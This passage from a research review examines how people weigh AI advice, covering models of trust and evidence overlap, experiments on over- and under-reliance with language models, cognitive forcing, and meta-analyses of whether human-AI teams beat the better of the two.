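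The person with 65% accuracy, full trust and 30% overlap enters the automation region once the model's accuracy passes about 72%. With no overlap, they would always improve on the model alone, however accurate it became. But if they also discounted the model to 0.285, the model alone would again do better above about 72%, because they would ignore too much of a strong model's evidence.

Impairment requires much more overlap: at full trust, the person must already have over half of the model's evidence, and the model must be fairly weak. If a 60% model shares 90% of its evidence with the 65% person, the pair is right 64.5% of the time, so the person would do better alone. Cutting trust to 0.285 brings the pair back up to 65.0%. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust is not always the right target, because some distrust protects people from a weak, redundant model. Under the formula,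 though, this person never loses as much as one percentage point at full trust.

Kong and colleagues show that a bigger model's knowledge need not overlap less with people's. If a doctor knows 30 of the 100 facts relevant to a diagnosis, and a model learns facts at random, then on average the doctor will already know 30% of the facts the model learns, whether it learns 20 or 80. To reduce the overlap, a developer would have to train the model on facts that doctors tend to miss.

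### What the ChatBench data show

Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench, a 2025 dataset by Serina Chang and colleagues. It covers 643 crowdworkers who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates use 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 of these workers, who answered alone, rated their confidence, saw the model's response and answered again.

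The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% of the time with a model's help. Workers who had GPT-4o's help still did worse than GPT-4o did by itself.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the model | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Model alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Estimated overlap | 7% | 13% |
| Change in accuracy under a simulated rule | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

The estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the models' evidence a little over a quarter of its ideal weight. At that level of trust, someone who was 65% sure of an answer would keep it until the model was about 90% sure of the opposite.

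In the last row, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the model disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the model in 92% of disagreements, while the real workers did so in 70%.

Part of this apparent distrust may just be a lack of information. Kong and colleagues measured the model's evidence by running it up to 50 times on each question and counting how often it was right. The workers saw only one response, so they could not know how often the model was right on that question. A confidence score might have recovered some of the loss without changing how people treat advice.

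The workers could also read the model's response, which gave them information the rule lacked. Kong and colleagues think this is why the workers did better than the rule when the model was Llama. Llama's reasoning was evidently often bad enough for them to notice.

The data provide little evidence about double-counting. They rule out the possibility that workers ignore overlap completely, but the overlap was too small to measure how much of it workers noticed. It was highest in maths, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

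### Radiologists who made both mistakes

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with professional radiologists gives better evidence of double-counting. Giving the radiologists contextual information about the patient that the model did not have improved their performance, but giving them the model's predictions did not, on average.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. In the example of the 65% person, making both errors gives the worst result in the table, 70.6%.

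Not knowing the model's confidence is a less likely reason for the radiologists to have stayed too close to their first assessments. As *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) points out, they received precise advice, such as a probability of pneumonia. Participants in that paper's experiment received vaguer recommendations and also stayed too close to their first assessments. In both experiments, the model was often more accurate than the people.

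Although the predictions had no average benefit, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reports that they made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, which implies that they helped in others.

### Misjudging your own accuracy

Li and Steyvers' rule of following whichever answer is more likely to be right is unreliable when people misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone is right 65% of the time but believes it is 80%, and that a well-calibrated model gives every prediction a confidence score of 75%. They will overrule the model whenever they disagree with it, and so be right only 65% of the time. Someone equally accurate who believed they were right 60% of the time would always follow the model and be right 75% of the time. Better information about the model would not help the first person, because they are wrong about their own accuracy,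 not the model's.

People seem to weigh their trust in a machine against their trust in themselves. Papantonis and Belle cite an experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators used automation only when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

Papantonis and Belle tested how self-confidence affects joint decisions, using 112 crowdworkers and a version of the 2020 income task. They chose 56 cases, split equally among the four combinations of high or low human and model confidence. They report that people's self-confidence significantly affected joint accuracy, and that comparing agreement or switch rates without accounting for it can mislead. If one group is less sure of its answers, it will switch more often, and a researcher may wrongly attribute the difference to the display.

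But the experiment varied self-confidence by using cases that people found easier or harder, so it cannot fully separate the effect of feeling unsure from the effect of a hard question.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Are You Really Sure?*, changing people's self-confidence to see whether their decisions improved. They compared three ways of correcting self-confidence: asking people to consider why their answer might be wrong, asking them to think of it as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Calibrating people's self-confidence improved their joint performance with the model, but made their reliance on it more rational only in some respects.

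### Experiments in which people give up their own judgement

The research so far suggests that people cling to their own answers, but two recent sets of experiments with language models seem to show the opposite.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that few texts mention so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and almost all of its answers were wrong.

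In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication with recorded responses, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Experiment | Declined without model | Declined with model | Right without model | Right with model |
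|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment the model's answer appeared automatically, and the results hardly changed. So choosing to ask for the answers was not the only reason people accepted them.

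Access to the model kept people from using knowledge they would otherwise have used. They answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly without the model and far fewer with it, even though they answered more questions when they had it. Under the payment rule, people in the fourth experiment would lose about 6.5 cents per question with the model and less than 1 cent without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their results also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold does not change and people just believe the model. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people on their own and 76 for those with the model. With a 10-cent reward for a right answer and a 10-cent penalty for a wrong one, answering pays on average whenever the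 chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who is 76% confident should therefore answer, and their mistake is being too confident in the first place.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a model's answer uncritically. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people and seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short justification.

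In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot for about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

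The 80% figure exaggerates how much judgement people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so some participants may have agreed with the chatbot without being swayed by it. The fall in accuracy from 46% when people worked alone to 32% when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure of the harm. Averaging the puzzles where the chatbot was right with those where it was wrong gives an accuracy of about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone.

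Time pressure does not seem to explain why people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer puzzles than those without a limit. But among people who opened the chatbot, those with the time limit followed 72% of its wrong answers, and those without it followed 75%.

A model's wrong answers can mislead experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped, so it does not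 show how many correct readings the radiologists abandoned.

### How people can do both

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers analysed different sets of questions. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 80 of them. The person follows the model 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and so answers 62 questions correctly, 56 by following it and 6 by rejecting it. Always following it would have given 80 correct answers. A researcher who studies all 100 questions will conclude that the person gives the model too little weight. Another who studies only the 20 questions the model got wrong will see that the person accepted 14 of its errors and conclude that the person trusts it too much.

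When real workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues counted this as undertrust because GPT-4o was usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

How much people rely on a model also depends on what they already know. In the formula, someone with no evidence of their own follows the model at any level of trust above zero. Few people remember the colour of a turtle in an animated film, so their acceptance of the model's answer is weak evidence of how much weight they would give it against a firm opinion of their own, such as a radiologist has after examining a scan.

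This cannot be the whole explanation, because access to the models also led some people to give wrong answers when they could have reached right ones. The order of events may account for some of these errors. The ChatBench workers had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's, but people in the film and puzzle experiments could consult the model first and might never have formed a view of their own.

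The last difference is whether people can find out that the model is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

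When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record gave the model no advantage. These participants had committed to an answer first, but that evidently did not protect them from being misled. People in a pilot study scored 47% on the questions, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the model's claims against.

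Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In the experiment that compared advisers, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on other people 65% of the time.

### Making people think first

Some designers try to stop people from accepting a model's answer too readily by making acceptance less automatic, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this: requiring people to decide before they saw the model's suggestion, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they asked. Taken together, the three reduced overreliance compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation.

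People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation might struggle to get staff to use them. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so those most inclined to accept answers unchecked may benefit least.

Cognitive forcing makes most sense where people accept a model's answers too readily. The ChatBench workers already had to answer first, and they gave GPT-4o's answers too little weight. More forcing could have strengthened their attachment to their own answers and made them less accurate.

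Paying people for accuracy has a modest effect. In the film experiments, it raised the share of right answers among people who had the model by five to seven percentage points, and they consulted the model slightly less often. In the third experiment, for example, they asked for its answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They were still less accurate than people who had no model. The stakes were only 10 cents, and Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether larger ones would do more. The experiments also cannot show whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious, because nearly all of the advice was wrong and ignoring it for any reason would have improved accuracy.

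Shaw and Nave's third experiment can separate those possibilities because half of the advice was right. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| Among people who opened the chatbot | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |

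People followed more of the right answers and rejected more of the wrong ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. They still accepted over half of the wrong answers. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with payment and feedback solved 46% of the puzzles, compared with 64% on a puzzle they did without the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which mattered more. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback can have a large effect without payment, although their models were extreme. In their first experiment, with 123 participants, feedback on four conversations gave only mixed evidence that people relied more on a model that was always right than on one that was right half the time. The difference was significant for how far people's confidence moved (p = .026) but not for whether the model changed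 their answer (p = .086).

Real models are usually much closer in quality than that. A model that is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of getting four out of four cases right, and one that is right 95% of the time has an 81% chance. After four correct answers, a user can't confidently tell which model they have. Feedback would have to cover many more cases, and outcomes often arrive slowly. An organisation could shorten the wait by having people practise on old cases with known outcomes, as long as the model makes similar errors on old and new cases.

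## Whether a person and a model together beat the better of the two

People sometimes cling to their own answers and sometimes accept a model's errors, and individual experiments have found both gains and losses from working with a model. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and looks for features associated with better or worse results.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Many experiments tested several displays or used several measures, so there were 370 results.

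The researchers express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (roughly, how much scores vary from person to person), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| People and AI together, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
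| The better of the two (complementarity) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is nine percentage points, as it was in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, these effects are a gain of about six points and a loss of about two.

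Despite the average result, the person and model together scored higher than the better of the two in 140 (44%) of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks, though some of those differences may be due to chance.

### Which party is stronger

People and AI together outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

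Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the pair 90%.

The AI was the stronger party in 249 of the 370 results. If the AI and the person had each been stronger in half of them, the same two estimates would have averaged −0.04. The overall loss therefore partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to study, and an organisation would learn more from finding out whether its people or the AI are better at its own task than from the overall figure.

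Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern could appear even if they were no better at deciding this. Suppose that people and a model make independent errors on 100 yes-or-no cases. When they disagree, people switch to the model's answer in 50% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong.

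| Right answers (invented figures) | Stronger person | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 70 |
| Model alone | 70 | 80 |
| Both right | 56 | 56 |
| Only the person right | 24 | 14 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 24 |
| Joint decision | 82.2 | 79.2 |

The two people are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but only the first does better with the model than either would alone. Both tend to keep their own answers, which causes more mistakes when the model is usually right.

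The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined fit the same pattern. But a person who performs worse than the model can still contribute, as people did in the experiments by Hemmer and colleagues.

### Confidence scores and explanations across studies

Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to complementarity in the 2024 meta-analysis.

| What people saw | Average *g* with it | Average *g* without it |
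|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
| Explanation | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Confidence scores and explanations made no significant difference to augmentation either. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less emphasis on both and instead study the type of task, the division of labour, and whether the person or the model performs better alone.

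The advice on explanations agrees with the larger randomised experiments, most of which found little or no benefit over showing a prediction and its confidence score. The data do not fully support the advice on confidence scores. Results were better by 0.17 with a score, and if the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.1 to 0.45. The meta-analysis cannot rule out a benefit of 0.3, which would be well worth having.

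It also compares different experiments, and those that showed confidence scores may have used different tasks, models or participants from those that didn't. It counts a badly calibrated score the same as a well-calibrated one.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the same studies and argues that researchers underestimate complementarity because they neglect how people learn to work with a model, especially when they find out whether their decisions were right.

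### Generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older kinds of model. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. They left out simple predictive models like the one in the 2020 income study, so the two meta-analyses have almost no experiments in common.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
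|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | 0.64, from 370 results | 0.53, from 1,955 results |
| Complementarity | −0.23, from 370 results | −0.35, from 171 results |

The general pattern is the same, even though the models are much more capable. The confidence intervals overlap (the new one runs from −0.52 to −0.18), so the figures do not show that complementarity has become harder to achieve. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight unusual experiments, the 2026 estimate shrank to −0.20.

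The complementarity figure also comes from only the 54 of 451 experiments that tested the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to run that test when they already suspect that the AI can match people. If so, the other 397 experiments could have had a different result.

Many of the 1,955 results concern writing, design and other creative work, where performance might mean speed or quality. These results are weaker evidence about doctors or loan officers who must choose between fixed options. In the 2024 data, average complementarity was −0.27 on decision tasks and 0.19 on creative ones, although the creative figure came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

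### What the 2026 results say about explanations

In the 2026 data, augmentation was greater in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it did not (*p* = .002). This seems to contradict the 2024 meta-analysis, where average augmentation was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without.

The new result concerns augmentation, meaning improvement over people working alone. This improvement can come from following a stronger model more often, so an explanation that only persuades people can increase it without making them any better at spotting errors.

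In the 2026 data, augmentation was larger when the AI was stronger than people, and the AI's advantage was concentrated in decision tasks. If explanations are more common in decision tasks than in creative ones, experiments that included explanations could plausibly show greater augmentation even if the explanations had no effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested each feature separately, without adjusting for the others or for the number of tests. With 20 tests, for example, a standard correction would require a *p*-value below .0025. The result for explanations would narrowly pass, but the correction would not account for other differences between the experiments.

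### Dividing the work

The 2026 meta-analysis also found greater augmentation (*p* = .005) and complementarity (*p* = .031) when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Neither result would remain significant after the correction for 20 tests.

In 2024 there was very little evidence on this, with only four results from three experiments. Their average was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three:

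- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists give feedback to an AI system, which then assessed the patient. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their feedback.
- Hemmer and colleagues let a model decide which images to classify itself and which to leave to a person. This gave 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the model.
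- Lai and colleagues had people edit summaries that an AI had written. The summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 that people achieved without the AI.

Dividing the work could help because each part goes to whoever does it better. But researchers may also choose to divide tasks when people and AI already have clearly different strengths, and those tasks offer more to gain under any arrangement. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is better evidence because it compared assignment with advice on the same kind of statement, and assignment was more accurate.

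### How far to trust the averages

Results vary so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. In the 2026 meta-analysis, chance accounts for only about 6% of the variation between complementarity results. The rest reflects real differences between experiments, many of which are still unexplained.

Results may depend partly on who takes part. In the 2026 data, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people (*p* < .001), so experiments on crowdworkers may understate how much AI helps people at work. The 2024 data support this less strongly. Complementarity averaged −0.29 for crowdworkers and −0.14 for others, but the difference was not significant. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23.

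The augmentation figures may be too high. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which would happen if small studies were more likely to be published when they succeeded. Neither meta-analysis found clear evidence of this for complementarity.

Another problem with the 2026 meta-analysis is that language models did most of the screening and data extraction. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the abstracts, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers. A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about whole papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if it missed nothing, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all the papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers at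 each stage themselves, and they acknowledge that larger independent audits are necessary.

#### Does taking the better of two scores bias the result?

A person and a model are complementary if together they beat whichever of them scored higher alone, but that higher score may be partly luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments in general, explains that the higher of two noisy estimates tends to overstate the higher true value. This makes the pair look worse by comparison than it is.

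Suppose that people and a model are each right 75% of the time in the long run, and that together they are right 77% of the time. An experiment tests them on 20 randomly chosen cases. The model's score will typically be about ten points too high or too low. Even if people's average stays at exactly 75%, the higher of the two scores will average about 79%. The pair will therefore appear, on average, two points worse than whichever scored higher, even though it is better than either alone in the long run.

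The bias falls below one point if the experiment uses 500 cases, or if one party is really ten points better than the other. It also shrinks if researchers pick cases so that the model's accuracy on them matches its long-run accuracy, as some do. It therefore matters most in small experiments where people and the model are about equally good. The studies in the 2024 meta-analysis used from 15 to 500 cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their method does not account for the extra noise when a study uses few cases.

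In the 2020 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people alone were right 61.9% of the time and the model 60%. People who had extra time on low-confidence cases and saw explanations also scored 61.9%, which was significantly better than the model (*p* = .004) but no better than people alone. If people alone had scored two points lower, the model would have been the better of the two, and the experiment would have looked like a success.

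This bias probably makes the average losses look somewhat larger than they are, but it is unlikely to explain them fully. The AI was often much better than people, and in those cases chance is unlikely to have decided which scored higher. The bias also makes the pair look worse when people are stronger than the AI, yet the 2024 meta-analysis still found gains there.

#### Rare but serious errors

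Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. One referee of the 2024 paper objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious errors.

In an invented example, a model reading 1,000 scans raises 18 false alarms and misses 2 cancers, while a doctor using the model raises 30 false alarms and misses none. The pair makes ten more errors than the model alone, so it fails the usual test of complementarity. But if missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as 1, the model's errors add up to 118 and the pair's to 30. To address this problem, Vaccaro and colleagues recommended measures that weight errors by their seriousness.

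### How much of the possible gain people achieve

The meta-analyses group together all cases in which a person and a model failed to beat the better of the two. In some of these experiments, people may have missed a real chance to do better, while in others even a perfect user could have gained almost nothing.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to tell these apart. They start with two scores:

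- The **baseline** is the score from always following whichever party is more accurate. Beating it means achieving complementarity.
- The **rational benchmark** is the score of an ideal user who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always chooses the better bet.

The difference between them is the most people could gain by choosing well between the two answers. An explanation can only help real people get closer to the benchmark. It can't raise the benchmark, because the ideal user already knows everything relevant about the case and the prediction.

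Suppose a person and a model agree on 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases and are right on 50 of them. They disagree on the other 40, which fall into four groups by the model's confidence.

| Disagreements (invented figures) | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| Very high confidence | 9 | 1 |
| High confidence | 7 | 3 |
| Low confidence | 4 | 6 |
| Very low confidence | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

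The model is right in 50 + 22 = 72 cases and the person in 68, so the baseline is 72. The ideal user follows the model in the first two groups and the person in the last two, which gives 50 + 9 + 7 + 6 + 8 = 80 correct cases, a possible gain of eight.

Now suppose that real people follow the model in 30 of the 40 disagreements and get 74 cases right. They have achieved complementarity, but only two of the eight possible extra right answers. To find out what went wrong, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal user would do if they also had to follow the model 30 times. That user would follow it in the first three groups, and get 50 + 9 + 7 + 4 + 8 = 78 cases right. This splits the missing six cases into two parts:

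- **Reliance loss** comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall. Here it is 80 − 78 = 2 cases, or 25% of the possible gain.
- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases. Here it is 78 − 74 = 4 cases, or 50% of the possible gain.

These people follow the model in 12 of the 18 disagreements where it is wrong. They need to become better at recognising which predictions to follow, rather than simply trust the model less. If they followed it in a random 20 disagreements, the same number as the ideal user, they would get only 70 cases right.

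Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they reanalysed the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People working with the model had done better than either people or the model alone, but had achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the model too often, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

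In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the model was so much more accurate than people that even the ideal user would barely have improved on it, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity, whatever information people were given. Telling people the model's accuracy led to a similar reliance loss to highlighting words in the reviews, but a smaller discrimination loss.

In a third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the model's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Having people answer first may therefore bring their overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them see which predictions are wrong.

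The method assumes that people choose one of the two existing answers, so it doesn't allow for someone who reaches a better third answer or settles on a price between two estimates. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when nearly every case is unique. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal user already knew the recorded outcomes, which gives that user credit for people's lucky guesses and exaggerates the possible gain. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases to avoid this problem.
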